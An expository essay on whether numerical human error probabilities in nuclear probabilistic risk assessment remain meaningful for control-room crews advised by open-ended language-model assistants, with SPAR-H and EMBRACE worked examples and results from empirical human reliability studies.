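# Whether numerical human error probabilities are meaningful for open-ended language-model advice

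## Human error probabilities and conversational advice

A human error probability (HEP) is the probability that a person or crew fails at a defined task under stated conditions. Engineers who assess nuclear power stations and other hazardous plants use HEPs because keeping a disturbance from becoming an accident depends on people as well as on pumps and valves. Human reliability analysis (HRA) is the wider study of how people in a technical system may fail at tasks that matter for safety. An analyst can do HRA in words alone, but in the nuclear industry the work usually produces a number, because the result is used in a larger calculation.

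Language models, programs that produce text in reply to text, make human error probabilities harder to interpret. Since late 2024, American nuclear plants have begun to install assistants that rely on these models. Their advice is open-ended, meaning that they answer in free text in a conversation, with no fixed list of possible questions or outputs. Someone who consults an assistant before acting still has a task and can still fail at it, but it is less clear that a numerical probability of that failure is meaningful.

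### The place of the number in a risk assessment

A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), also known as a probabilistic safety assessment, combines the probabilities of equipment and human failures into accident frequencies. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, defines risk by three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences are. In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, a conference paper from the Halden research project in Norway, Bye (2026) treats these questions as the core of PRA and holds that they stay the same whatever technology a plant installs.

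The analyst begins with an initiating event, a disturbance such as a burst pipe or the loss of outside power, and estimates how often it occurs per year of operation. The analyst then lists what must go right afterwards. The reactor must shut down, water must reach the fuel, and something must carry the heat away. An event tree shows this list as a diagram that forks at each item into success and failure. Each path through the tree is a possible accident sequence, and its frequency is the frequency of the initiating event multiplied by the probability of the branch taken at each fork. The plant's core damage frequency is the sum of the frequencies of all the paths that end in damaged fuel.

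At some forks the outcome depends on the crew. There the analyst enters a human failure event, which is defined by its effect on the plant, such as "the crew does not isolate the leaking steam generator before it fills with water". The crew may have misread a gauge, argued for too long or closed the wrong valve. These causes matter a great deal for estimating the probability, but the tree combines them into one event with a single HEP.

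Some invented round figures show the arithmetic. Suppose an initiating event happens once in 500 years of operation, or 0.002 times a year. The crew fails to respond correctly with probability 0.1, and a later safeguard then fails with probability 0.01. The frequency of that sequence is

0.002 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.000002 per year,

or twice in a million years. With an HEP of 0.01 in place of 0.1, the result falls to twice in ten million years. An error of a factor of ten in the HEP therefore passes undiminished into the frequency of every sequence that runs through that fork. Each probability is also conditional on what has already happened along the path: the 0.1 belongs to a crew that has this particular emergency on its hands, with the alarms, time limits and equipment that come with it.

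### A worked estimate

There are several methods for estimating a human error probability. One of the simplest is SPAR-H (Standardized Plant Analysis Risk–Human Reliability Analysis), which the NRC published in August 2005 as NUREG/CR-6883. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, 2022) describes a newer method that NRC staff developed. SPAR-H is convenient here because a whole estimate fits into a few lines.

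The NRC's guidance for its own risk analysts has five steps. In the first three, which are enough to produce a number, the analyst decides whether the human failure event involves diagnosis, action or both, rates the conditions, and calculates the human error probability (HEP). The analyst then adjusts the HEP for dependency, the degree to which one failure makes another more likely, and checks the result against a minimum value.

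In SPAR-H, diagnosis covers working out what is happening and deciding what to do. Its nominal human error probability (HEP), the starting value before any adjustment for conditions, is 0.01. The nominal HEP for action, such as turning a switch or opening a valve, is 0.001. When a human failure event involves both, the analyst calculates the two values separately and adds them.

The conditions enter as performance shaping factors. A performance shaping factor is a condition, such as time pressure or interface quality, that raises or lowers an HEP. SPAR-H has eight of them: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, the ergonomics of the equipment, fitness for duty, and work processes. The analyst picks a level for each one, and each level carries a multiplier. Ordinary conditions have a multiplier of 1. For diagnosis, high stress has a multiplier of 2 and high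 complexity a multiplier of 5. A crew that must diagnose a highly complex fault under high stress, with everything else ordinary, therefore gets

HEP = 0.01 × 2 × 5 = 0.1.

The estimate is that one such attempt in ten fails. Plain multiplication goes wrong when conditions are bad enough, because the product can pass 1 and no probability can. SPAR-H therefore prescribes a correction when three or more factors are adverse. With N for the nominal value and F for the product of all the multipliers,

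HEP = N·F / (N·(F − 1) + 1).

The formula is equivalent to multiplying the odds of failure by F, whereas plain multiplication applies F to the probability. A nominal value of 0.01 means odds of 1 to 99. If F is 100, the odds become 100 to 99, and the probability is just above one half. The probability stays below 1 however large the odds become. The table adds a third adverse factor to the crew example above and compares the two calculations.

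| Conditions for diagnosis | F | Plain product | Corrected HEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| High stress (×2), high complexity (×5) | 10 | 0.10 | does not apply |
| The same, with poor procedures (×5) | 50 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| The same, with barely adequate time (×10) instead | 100 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| The same, with no procedures at all (×50) instead | 500 | 5.00 | 0.83 |

Two analysts who assign the same ratings will calculate the same error probability, but it may not match how often crews make errors. Specialists argued about this long before anyone proposed a language model for a control room. Boring and Blackman, of Idaho National Laboratory, traced the origins of the SPAR-H multipliers in a separate paper, and most of them come from an older method.

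### A tube rupture with an assistant in the room

The difficulty with conversational advice is easier to see in a hypothetical case, which describes no existing plant or product.

In a pressurised water reactor, hot water under high pressure circulates through the core and then through thousands of thin tubes inside large vessels called steam generators. Heat passes through the tube walls into separate water, which boils, and the steam drives the turbine. If a tube breaks, radioactive water from the reactor side flows into the steam side, whose pipes lead out of the containment building. The crew must recognise the break, find out which steam generator it is in, close off that generator, and lower the pressure on the reactor side until the leak stops. If they take too long, the steam generator can fill with water, and its relief valves may then release contaminated water and steam into the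 open air.

Pressure and water level on the reactor side fall, a radiation monitor on the steam side may sound, and the level in one steam generator rises although nobody is feeding it more water. Falling pressure alone could also indicate other accidents, such as a leak inside the containment building, which requires a different response. The human failure event is that the crew fails to diagnose the tube rupture in time. Under high stress and high complexity, its SPAR-H probability is 0.1, as calculated above. This is the unassisted baseline, the HEP for the same task without the language model.

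Suppose the supervisor's desk has a terminal where the crew can type questions to an assistant. The assistant answers from the plant's procedures and current plant data, and it has no connection to any valve or switch. One supervisor might type, "What makes pressure fall when the containment looks normal?" Another, facing the same alarms, might type, "Confirm that this is a leak inside containment." The second question assumes a wrong diagnosis. The two supervisors may get quite different answers, and each may ask a follow-up question that nobody foresaw. A third supervisor may not use the terminal at all.

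Control rooms have long had other kinds of advice. An alarm either sounds or stays silent, correctly or incorrectly, and an analyst can ask what the crew would do in each of the four cases. A computerised procedure, which shows the steps of a written procedure on a screen, has far more states, but its steps and branching points are finite and were all written in advance. A patient analyst could go through them, suppose that the wrong step appeared at a given moment, and judge whether the crew would notice. No such list exists for the assistant, because its answer depends on the wording of the question, the conversation so far and the documents the software retrieved.

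Bye also argues that engineers can test a controller for its intended use if they confine it to limited inputs and outputs. He notes that some machine-learning programs give the same output for the same input, so engineers can validate them like other software. Language models, however, can hallucinate, producing false statements in fluent prose, so nobody can trust them completely. He contrasts the 94% correct-answer rate that might please a developer with the failure rates near one in a million that nuclear process control requires.

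The contrast is a fair warning to developers, but it compares two different quantities. A crew in a PRA never has a failure probability near one in a million; the worked estimate came to one in ten. Plants reach very low accident frequencies by combining several safeguards, including the crew. A 6% rate of wrong answers also would not mean a 6% HEP, because the crew may catch or ignore a wrong answer, or misunderstand a right one. An HEP for the tube rupture has to cover the crew and the assistant together, and the assistant's accuracy is only one part of that.

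None of the eight factors in SPAR-H represents an adviser such as the assistant. The nearest is probably ergonomics, which covers displays and other equipment that the crew relies on for information. A good interface has a multiplier of 0.5 for diagnosis, which lowers the crew's HEP from 0.1 to 0.05. A missing or misleading interface has a multiplier of 50 and brings the number of adverse factors to three, so the correction applies and the HEP rises to 0.83. The same assistant could deserve either rating, depending on what it wrote that night. An analyst could perhaps choose a value in between, but the method offers no guidance on which.

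Bye leaves open whether a language model that supports diagnosis must always be right, and whether it should offer possible causes for the crew to explore or present a finished diagnosis. He also asks whether operators would trust it when it fails and distrust it when it is correct. These design questions matter for an HEP because an HEP is specific to a task, and a crew that reads a list of four candidate causes has a different task from a crew that reads one confident conclusion.

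### What plants use now

The assistants in American plants today differ less from the hypothetical one than one might expect. On 18 August 2026 Atomic Canyon (2026), a Californian company, announced that its Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) was available across the North American nuclear fleet. The company developed it with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sets standards for how plants operate; EPRI, which does research for the electricity industry; and the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), a trade association. Plants that belong to these bodies can use it.

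NIVA has two working parts, which plants piloted for six months. The Knowledge Assistant answers plain-language questions and cites its source records in the answer. According to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026), it draws on NRC regulatory guides and technical reports, NEI guidance, INPO standards and EPRI reports. The Operating Experience Assistant searches accounts of past plant events by meaning as well as by keyword, and the user can then ask follow-up questions about the results. A third part, for troubleshooting, is in development, and Atomic Canyon plans to pilot it before the end of 2026.

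All of this advice is open-ended, but it comes from documents. A crew with a tube rupture could learn from NIVA how earlier crews had mistaken one accident for another, but they could not learn from those sources which of their own steam generators was leaking. The citations help a reader who has time to open them. They are less protection for a crew with only minutes to act, because a sentence can cite a genuine document and still misreport it.

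Other products work more directly with the plant. Atomic Canyon's Neutron platform, which the Diablo Canyon plant in California installed in 2024, connects to a station's own procedures, licensing documents and maintenance history. According to NEI Magazine, a plant worker types a question and gets an answer from the plant's private servers. Nuclearn, a competitor based in Phoenix, launched Equipment AI in July 2026. It combines sensor data with operator logs, procedures and design documents so that staff can diagnose equipment problems and manage alarms in real time (Nuclearn, 2026). The company reports that several plants already use it and respond to alarms faster, but gives no figures for how much faster or how often the diagnoses are right. Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, has developed PRO-AID, a tool for real-time diagnosis. According to Human Progress' *Nuclear Power Is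 Back and Now AI Can Help Manage the Reactors*, the tool uses language models to notify staff of a fault and explain it.

So plants or laboratories already have each part of the hypothetical assistant: the conversation, the plant's own procedures, the live data and the diagnosis. The remaining step is to combine them in the control room for use during an emergency. This may happen first in training. Halldale's *AI Comes to Nuclear Plant Operator Simulators* reported in October 2026 that Nuclearn and the simulator company GSE Solutions are building AI into the simulators operators practise on.

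The operators of nearly all 94 American nuclear reactors had received an offer to integrate AI during the year, and most had accepted, according to a report by the magazine IEEE Spectrum quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026). They typically use it for paperwork, such as searching records, preparing regulatory filings and finding out how someone solved a similar problem before. The magazine stresses that the language models from Nuclearn and Atomic Canyon report to humans and "don't go anywhere near power plant operations."

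That separation rules out accidents in which a model moves a valve by itself, but it does less to prevent the kind an HEP describes, in which a person moves the valve after reading something. NIVA's stated aims already go beyond search. *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project* (Austin, 2026), a set of EPRI slides for an NRC symposium in March, lists decision support alongside knowledge retrieval and safety compliance, and labels every screenshot of the assistant's answers as unverified output. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) likewise describes a tool that helps plant operators navigate documents to make better-informed decisions and solve problems.

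Bye defines the control loop by function, as whatever directly influences the state of the plant in real time, including human operators. An engineer who searches event reports at a desk is outside the loop and has time to think, and in Bye's view this use raises few regulatory concerns. If a plant used the same software, unchanged, to advise operators during an event, it would have to meet the same demands as any other advisory system in the control room.

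Work outside the loop can also lead to human failure events. A maintenance engineer who acts on a wrong answer can leave a component in a faulty state that nobody discovers until an emergency months later. PRA has long had a category for such latent failures, and Bye reports that many analysts wonder whether they will become more dominant. The question of whether a numerical error probability is meaningful already arises for these failures with the tools plants have now, though the tube rupture is easier to reason about because it involves a short time and a single diagnosis.

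### The dispute

There are two main views on whether analysts should assign a human error probability (HEP) to a crew that takes open-ended advice from a language model. One is that the HEP would be meaningless, because an error rate requires counting errors over similar occasions, and free-text conversations with a program that changes between versions don't provide them. The other is that analysts still need a bounded estimate, meaning a range or pessimistic limit instead of a single best value, because the event tree still branches at that point and a plant that leaves the number out has implicitly chosen one. Bye is closer to the second view, since he expects the industry to keep relying on probabilistic risk assessment for systems that include AI. A third option is qualitative human reliability analysis, which identifies possible errors, their causes and safeguards without assigning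 probabilities. Whether analysts should use language models to produce human reliability analyses is a separate question.

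## What an error probability asserts, and how past estimates have held up

People who call a human error probability (HEP) meaningless for a crew with a conversational assistant usually take it to be the frequency of errors across many similar attempts. That reading is natural, though risk analysts have also treated an HEP as a measure of their own belief, or merely as a score that ranks tasks by difficulty. An event tree looks the same under all three readings, but each reading calls for different evidence to show that the number is wrong.

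### Frequency, belief and rank

Read as a frequency, a human error probability of 0.1 means that if crews repeatedly faced the same task under the same conditions, one attempt in ten would fail in the long run. Repeated trials can refute such a claim. For the NRC's *International HRA Empirical Study*, published in 2014, researchers at Halden put 14 licensed crews through simulated accidents. In one of these, a tube rupture without the usual radiation readings, seven crews did not identify and isolate the ruptured steam generator in time. If the true probability were 0.1, seven or more of 14 independent crews would fail in about one in 5,500 such experiments, so 0.1 is too low for that task.

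Small probabilities are much harder to check. If the HEP is p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. So an experimenter needs 299 attempts without a failure to be 95% confident that an HEP is below 0.01, and 2,995 to be equally confident that it is below 0.001.

A frequency also depends on which attempts are grouped together. The same 14 crews also faced a simpler tube rupture, with the radiation readings intact, and only one crew failed. The human failure event was worded identically in both cases. Pooling them gives eight failures in 28 attempts, or 0.29, which describes neither situation. An analyst could also sort the attempts by crew, time of day or the supervisor's experience. Each added detail leaves fewer past attempts to count, and a description specific enough to fit only the current emergency leaves none.

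Philosophers call this the reference class problem. An event belongs to many classes with different rates, and one cannot tell from the counts alone which class is the right one. Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the problem affects every serious account of probability, not only those based on frequencies, because a probability always depends on what one takes as given. He proposed treating conditional probability as the basic notion, so that "how likely is this crew to fail?" is an incomplete question until someone adds the conditions. The usual definition of an HEP partly does this by including the phrase "under stated conditions", but the analyst must still decide which conditions to state.

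An HEP can instead express a degree of belief. George Apostolakis, an engineer who worked on nuclear risk assessment, defended this reading in 1990, arguing that PRA deals with events too rare to estimate by counting. The probability then represents what the analyst knows, and the analyst revises it by Bayes' theorem as evidence arrives. Terje Aven, a Norwegian risk researcher, says that an analyst who assigns 0.1 to a crew's failure is as uncertain about it as about drawing one particular ball from an urn of ten. On his account, there is no true probability for the analyst's judgement to match. He therefore wants analysts to report the strength of their knowledge alongside the probability, since one may assign 0.1 after a hundred simulator runs and another may assign it as a guess.

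A single success or failure cannot show that such a belief was wrong. But the belief can be criticised if it contradicts the analyst's other probabilities, if it does not change in response to relevant evidence, or if the analyst is badly calibrated, for example when events given a probability of 0.1 happen far more often than one time in ten. Researchers in nuclear safety developed ways to test experts on questions whose answers become known afterwards. In the early 1980s the NRC was evaluating techniques for obtaining HEPs and their uncertainty bounds from expert judgement. But measuring calibration requires counting outcomes over a set of cases, so this interpretation also faces the reference class problem.

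On the most modest reading, HEPs only rank tasks, so a task with an HEP of 0.1 deserves attention before one with 0.01. The ranking is wrong if crews fail more often at the tasks with lower HEPs. Many practitioners are comfortable with this reading because they think the main benefit of an analysis is to show where the risks come from and where to spend money on reducing them. However, a ranking is not enough for a PRA. If every HEP in the model were too low by a factor of three, the human failures would still be in the right order, but the core damage frequency would be too low and people would look safer relative to pumps and valves than they are.

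### Four tests of meaning

These readings have more in common than the arguments between their supporters suggest. Nobody can count failures, or hold a definite belief about one, without saying what a failure is and on which occasions it might happen. A belief that no evidence could change says nothing about crews. And a ranking is idle if nobody would act on it. A meaningful HEP should therefore have four things:

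1. A defined failure. Two observers of the same crew would agree on whether it had failed.
2. A defined set of occasions. The analyst can say which situations the number covers and which it does not.
3. Evidence that could revise it. Someone can name a result, obtainable in practice, that would raise or lower the number.
4. A decision that depends on it. With a sufficiently different value, the plant or its regulator would do something else.

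The requirement that the number inform a decision differs from the others, because a number can be well founded and still be useless. It is on the list because the decision determines how accurate the number must be. An estimate that may be wrong by a factor of ten is good enough if the plant's operators would do the same thing anywhere in that range.

An observed error rate depends on how failure is defined, as the tube ruptures at Halden show. All 14 crews eventually found and isolated the ruptured steam generator, even without the radiation readings. Seven were counted as failures because they took longer than the definition allowed. A more generous time limit would have lowered the observed rate even if every crew had acted the same way. *Lessons Learned on Benchmarking from the International Human Reliability Analysis Empirical Study* accordingly recommends defining human failure events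 clearly.

### An old quarrel

In 1990 Edward Dougherty, an HRA practitioner, complained that existing methods treated operators too much like components. The methods estimated the probability that someone would skip or fumble a step, but they dealt poorly with how people come to misunderstand a situation. He called for a second generation of methods that would account for operators' thinking and circumstances.

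The psychologist Erik Hollnagel objected to the concept itself, arguing that "human error" is not a kind of event that happens to individual actions at some rate. He thought that people adjust what they do to the conditions, that the same habits succeed one day and fail the next, and that the variation worth studying is in the context. An engineer can add up the failure rates of a pump's parts, but Hollnagel denied that human work can be broken down in the same way. If he is right, better data would not reveal the value of an HEP detached from its circumstances, because it lacks both a defined failure and a defined set of occasions.

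Practitioners responded partly by changing their methods. With ATHEANA (A Technique for Human Event Analysis), which the NRC developed, analysts look for circumstances in which an error becomes likely before they judge its probability. Even Hollnagel, the sharpest critic of the HEP, included probabilities in his 1998 method, CREAM (Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method). Its basic version gives wide intervals according to how much control people have over their situation. The highest interval is 0.1 to 1, for people acting almost at random, and the lowest is 0.000005 to 0.01, for people who can plan ahead.

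The Halden tube ruptures support his point about context, since failures rose from one in 14 to seven in 14 when a few readings were lost. But observers could measure that change, and an analyst who knew about the missing readings could have expected it. The result is therefore a good reason to make an HEP conditional on the circumstances, but a much weaker reason to give up HEPs.

The other possible reply was to compare predictions with what people do, and this took a long time. *Human Reliability Analysis* (French, 2010) still called for much more comparative research on the methods before anyone placed reasonable trust in them. *Expanding the Causal Logic Foundations of Human Reliability Analysis* (Levine, 2025) names the lack of validated models and data as a continuing obstacle.

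### Estimates checked against known error rates

A fair comparison has to cover both accuracy and agreement. Boring, Hendrickson and colleagues (2008) say in *Issues in Benchmarking Human Reliability Analysis Methods* that a valid method must give accurate results across the situations it is meant for and across competent teams. They compare the problem to marking essays, where two examiners may give the same grade every time without the grade reflecting what the student knows.

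In Britain in the 1990s, Barry Kirwan and his colleagues ran the best-known test of how accurate human error probability (HEP) estimates are. Thirty assessors, ten for each of three methods, estimated HEPs for thirty tasks whose real error rates the researchers already knew. In THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction), the assessor breaks a task into small steps and looks up a probability for each. In HEART (Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique), the assessor starts with the probability for a general type of task and multiplies it to account for conditions that make errors more likely. The third method, JHEDI, is a quicker technique from the British nuclear industry.

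The estimates as a whole correlated significantly with the known values, and so did the individual estimates of 23 assessors. Kirwan counted an estimate as precise if it came within a factor of ten of the known value. On average, 72% of estimates met this standard, with a range of 60% to 87%. These figures come from the summary in *Estimating the impact of label design on reducing the risk of medication errors*, which applies HEART to hospital drugs.

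A margin of a factor of ten in either direction is generous. If a task's true HEP is 0.01, any estimate from 0.001 to 0.1 falls within it, so an assessor who wrote 0.01 for every task might do quite well. Those estimates would not correlate with the known values, however. Most of the real assessors' estimates did, so they could evidently tell error-prone tasks from safer ones. Still, more than a quarter of the real estimates were off by more than a factor of ten.

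### Thirteen teams and fourteen crews

The International HRA Empirical Study tested predictions of entire emergencies. Each crew worked through a simple and a complicated tube rupture, and a simple and a complicated loss of feedwater, the water that the steam generators boil. Thirteen teams of analysts used various methods to predict the HEPs from written descriptions. The study was blind. The crews did not know which accidents they would face, the staff who analysed their performance had not seen the predictions, and the group that assessed the predictions did not yet know how the crews had done.

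The table gives some of the results the NRC reports, from hard tasks to easy ones. Some totals are lower because only half the crews had that version of the scenario, or because simulator problems spoiled four runs.

| Task | Crews that failed |
|---|---|
| Notice within five minutes that a relief valve is leaking after closing it | 7 of 7 |
| Start emergency cooling before the steam generators run dry, with two false level readings | 7 of 10 |
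| Identify and isolate the ruptured steam generator without radiation readings | 7 of 14 |
| Lower the reactor pressure promptly, with a pump fault | 2 of 14 |
| Identify and isolate the ruptured steam generator, ordinary case | 1 of 14 |
| Isolate a relief valve that does not close | 0 of 7 |

The predicted human error probabilities disagreed widely. Even after the assessors set aside the highest and lowest prediction for each event, the rest could differ by a factor of about 100 for a single tube-rupture event. For the loss of feedwater, the factor was about ten. Many teams were too optimistic about the hardest tasks. One team put the probability of missing the leaking relief valve at 0.025, but all seven crews missed it. The team had assumed that a crew in the right procedure would have nothing left to diagnose.

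No method was consistently high or low. The NRC warns regulators about this because they often assume that a certain method is pessimistic by nature and so safe for a first screening.

The observations were least informative for the easy tasks. When none of 14 crews failed, the 90% interval for the HEP ran from 0.0001 to 0.13, so almost any prediction fitted. The assessors therefore also ranked the events by how difficult the crews found them, including near misses, and gave this ranking more weight than the comparison with the intervals. Taken together, the predictions put the four hardest tube-rupture events in the right order but hardly separated the easier ones, and individual teams' predictions often got the order wrong.

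Even the failure counts need careful interpretation. In the emergency cooling task, false readings hid the low water levels at which the procedure told crews to start cooling. Three crews still started in time, but two did so because their earlier actions had raised the reactor pressure, which was another reason to start. Only one crew had worked out that the gauges were wrong. Three successes in ten is therefore a correct count under the definition but a poor guide to how often crews diagnose false readings. The researchers also designed some scenarios to be hard, and the crews had fewer people than usual, so the rates do not apply directly to a real control room.

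### When analysts share a method

In the Halden study, only one team applied each method, with one exception, which made it hard to separate the method's faults from the analysts'. *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2014) describes a follow-up study at an American plant, in which two teams applied most of the methods. The nine teams could visit the plant, watch a crew in training and interview the trainers, as analysts would in an ordinary assessment.

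Only four crews took part, and the study has results for four human failure events. All four crews failed at the hardest event and three failed at the next hardest. No crew failed at the other two, though only three crews attempted one of them. Most teams ranked the events correctly. For most events, two teams using the same method came within about a factor of ten of each other, although the SPAR-H teams agreed less closely. Many teams again gave too low a probability for the hardest event. Every team recognised the easiest event, an uncomplicated tube rupture, but their HEPs for it varied a good deal. Liao and colleagues take this as a sign that the field has no agreed baseline for good conditions.

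Much of the disagreement came from choices the methods leave open. Analysts had to decide how finely to divide a task, how long each part would take, whether the crew would catch its own mistakes and how bad a condition had to be to get a worse rating. One estimate was wildly different because the team had misunderstood the definition of the failure. More thorough qualitative analysis usually gave a better understanding of the scenario but did not reliably produce a better number. Liao and colleagues blame this partly on weak links between the description of the crew's difficulties and the calculation that follows.

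The agreement was still better than the researchers had expected from the Halden results. The teams may have learned from the earlier study, benefited from the plant visit, or found American crews easier to predict, but four crews are too few to tell which.

### Counting small tasks

One way to reduce the dependence on judgement is to count errors on small, frequent tasks. A crew seldom has a tube rupture, even in training, but it reads gauges, moves between procedures and operates switches in every simulator session. For HuREX (Human Reliability data EXtraction), a database from the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute, observers record how often crews had to perform each kind of small task and how often they got it wrong. The error rate is the number of errors divided by the number of times the task was required.

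The institute's EMBRACE method combines these rates into an HEP for a whole human failure event. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The EMBRACE Methodology for Human Reliability Analysis*, who include its developers, describe two parts that the analyst adds together. One is the probability that the crew runs out of time:

P(too late) = 1 − Φ[ln(Tₐ/Tᵣ)/σ].

Here Tₐ is the time available, Tᵣ is the time the crew requires, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ is 0.3403, which the developers estimated from response times in simulators. If a crew has 20 minutes, the probability of being late is 0.02 when it typically needs 10 minutes and 0.20 when it typically needs 15. Five extra minutes, perhaps spent on questions to an assistant, would raise this part of the HEP tenfold.

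The other part covers errors of thought and execution. The analyst splits the relevant procedure steps into primitive tasks, of which there are 22 types, and takes a basic error probability for each. Reading a simple value has 0.00011, diagnosing 0.00216, moving to another procedure 0.00562 and operating a simple switch 0.00184. Multipliers then adjust for conditions such as high stress, which counts five times. Suppose that a path consists of one diagnosis, one change of procedure and one switch, all under high stress. The sum is

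5 × (0.00216 + 0.00562 + 0.00184) = 0.048.

Finally, the analyst multiplies by the probability that colleagues fail to catch the mistake. If that probability is 0.2 (an invented figure), the result is 0.01. The crew with ten minutes to spare then has a total HEP of about 0.03.

This does better on the evidence test, because more simulator sessions can change the basic probabilities. But there are less data than the long table of values suggests. Six different ways of checking or reading an instrument share the value 0.00011, and diagnosing has the same value as predicting, so the developers probably pooled tasks whose errors were too rare to estimate separately. Adding up small tasks also assumes, contrary to Hollnagel, that human work can be taken apart this way. A crew can perform every small task properly and still pursue the wrong goal, as several did at Halden while the steam generators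 ran dry.

Kim and colleagues give an uncertainty factor of two for HEPs between 0.03 and 0.5 and of ten for those below 0.001. These factors describe uncertainty within the method and are smaller than the hundredfold differences between methods at Halden. The paper tests how easy the method's software is to use but doesn't test whether crews fail at the calculated rates. The method also requires a written procedure that the analyst can break into primitive tasks, and the paper's list of these tasks doesn't include asking an adviser a question and judging the reply.

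### A fair standard for advised operators

Competent analysts can usually tell hard conventional tasks from easy ones, and their estimates often fall within a factor of ten of the observed failure rate. Nobody has shown that they can do much better. The human error probabilities already in use are not precise to two significant figures or based on thousands of recorded emergencies, so it would be unreasonable to reject an estimate for a crew advised by a language model for lacking either.

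The weak record of past estimates does not justify guessing. Estimates were least accurate, and tended to be too low, when instruments misled the crew or the procedure did not fit the situation. Crews have most reason to consult an assistant in those same situations, so an analyst who estimates an HEP for an advised crew should expect the estimate to be too low. The analyst should give a range at least as wide as the known disagreement between analysts, unless direct evidence supports a narrower one. The estimate should also pass the four tests that apply to any HEP.

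Testing an HEP doesn't take an enormous number of trials if the task is hard enough. An HEP of 0.1 would be doubtful after 29 successes in a row. Comparing results with the unassisted baseline is often easier still. If seven of 14 crews failed without an assistant and one of 14 comparable crews failed with it, a difference at least that large would arise by chance only about one time in thirty, although both failure rates would be known only roughly.

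## Defining the failure when advice is free text

A trial that compares crews with and without an assistant needs an agreed definition of failure and an agreed set of situations. The objection from openness is that free-text advice removes both. The human error probability (HEP) for an advised crew depends partly on the text of the advice, which does not exist until someone types a question. The analyst can specify the alarms, the time limit and the staffing in advance, but not the advice the crew will read.

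### The objection from openness

Some invented exchanges during the tube rupture show where the difficulty lies. In all of them the leak is in steam generator B.

Nobody can list every answer the assistant might give. Suppose the supervisor types, "Level in B is rising with its feed shut off. What now?" The assistant might reply that B has a ruptured tube and that the crew should isolate it. Or it might suggest a water sample from B, a comparison with the other steam generators or a slower cooldown, and it could phrase any of these as an instruction or as a possibility. After a hundred simulator runs, the analyst would have a hundred answers, and the next might resemble none of them. Of the four tests for a meaningful HEP, this puts the one about evidence in doubt, because it is unclear how well the answers so far predict later ones.

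The operator's wording also affects the answer. If the supervisor asks, "What would raise the level in B with no feed?", the assistant puts a tube rupture at the top of its list. If the question is "Could B's level gauge be reading high?", the assistant correctly explains how such gauges drift. The plant is in the same state both times, and neither question breaks a rule. This variation makes it hard to define the set of occasions to which an HEP applies. An analyst must either estimate a separate HEP for every way of putting the question or pool the conversations and get a number that depends on how often supervisors ask in each way, which nobody has recorded.

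Advice can be partly right. Suppose the rupture is in steam generator B, and the model says, "This is a tube rupture in steam generator A. Isolate A and lower the reactor pressure." The accident and the response are right, but the steam generator is wrong. A crew that follows this advice loses a healthy steam generator it could have used for cooling. It may then notice that B is still filling and isolate it with a minute to spare. Depending on how failure is defined, this could count as a failure because the crew acted on false advice, or as a success because it isolated B in time.

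Later turns depend on earlier ones. Early in the event the supervisor mentions that the radiation monitor on steam generator B gave a false alarm last week. Ten minutes later she asks which steam generator is leaking, and the assistant replies, "B or C. The radiation reading on B may not be reliable." Without her earlier remark it would have named B. The EMBRACE method treats reading a gauge as a small task with its own error rate. Asking a question and judging the reply is harder to treat this way, because the reply to a fourth question depends on the previous three, so the rate would not be constant. Each conversation, however long, is closer to one observation than to many, which makes evidence scarcer and the set of occasions harder to define.

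The remaining test, that a decision should depend on the number, still applies to open-ended advice, because a plant must decide whether to put the terminal on the supervisor's desk. The objection goes beyond scarce data. More simulator sessions would help with tube ruptures, which are also rare, but with an assistant in the room, the analyst first needs a reason to think that one session is evidence about another.

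If free language alone were the problem, however, the objection would rule out HEPs for ordinary crews too. The 14 crews at Halden talked throughout every scenario in sentences that nobody had listed, and each remark depended on earlier ones, but the researchers could still count how many crews isolated the steam generator in time. A defender of the objection can point out that licensed operators share their training and that one crew's misunderstanding did not spread to the next, whereas the same assistant might repeat a bad answer in every control room that uses it. That difference is real, but it concerns how well the observed sessions represent future ones, which the use of free text does not determine by itself.

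### Finding a place for the assistant in an existing method

An analyst who decides to go ahead needs a category for the assistant. In *Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence*, Skogstad, Boring and Hayes (2024) ask whether analysts can keep using the same methods when people's tasks change. They point out that each method has fixed task types and context factors, such as SPAR-H's performance shaping factors, with no separate category for an AI system. They add that analysts are unlikely to understand fully how such a system will affect people, and that a system that keeps learning will soon make the analysis out of date. The paper draws on their experience and on interviews from a Norwegian project about risk regulation, so it identifies problems without measuring them.

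Skogstad and colleagues suggest four existing factors that could cover AI. The most obvious is the human-machine interface, which SPAR-H includes under ergonomics along with the adequacy of software. The analyst could also treat the assistant as changing the complexity of the task, or ask whether the crew has enough training to deal with it. The fourth is teamwork, which is a factor in Petro-HRA, a method for the petroleum industry. It would suit an AI system that people regarded as a colleague. They said in 2024 that this idea still seemed like science fiction, though it seems less so now that an assistant can answer follow-up questions.

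The choice matters because the factors have different multipliers. The table applies each to the tube-rupture diagnosis, whose HEP without the assistant is 0.1. SPAR-H has no teamwork factor, so the last row uses work processes, which is probably the closest.

| Factor used for the assistant | HEP if the assistant helps | HEP if it hinders |
|---|---|---|
| Ergonomics | 0.05 (good, ×0.5) | 0.50 (poor, ×10) |
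| Complexity | 0.04 (moderate, ×2 in place of ×5) | 0.10 (already at the highest level) |
| Experience and training | 0.05 (high, ×0.5) | 0.50 (low, ×10) |
| Work processes | 0.08 (good, ×0.8) | 0.17 (poor, ×2) |

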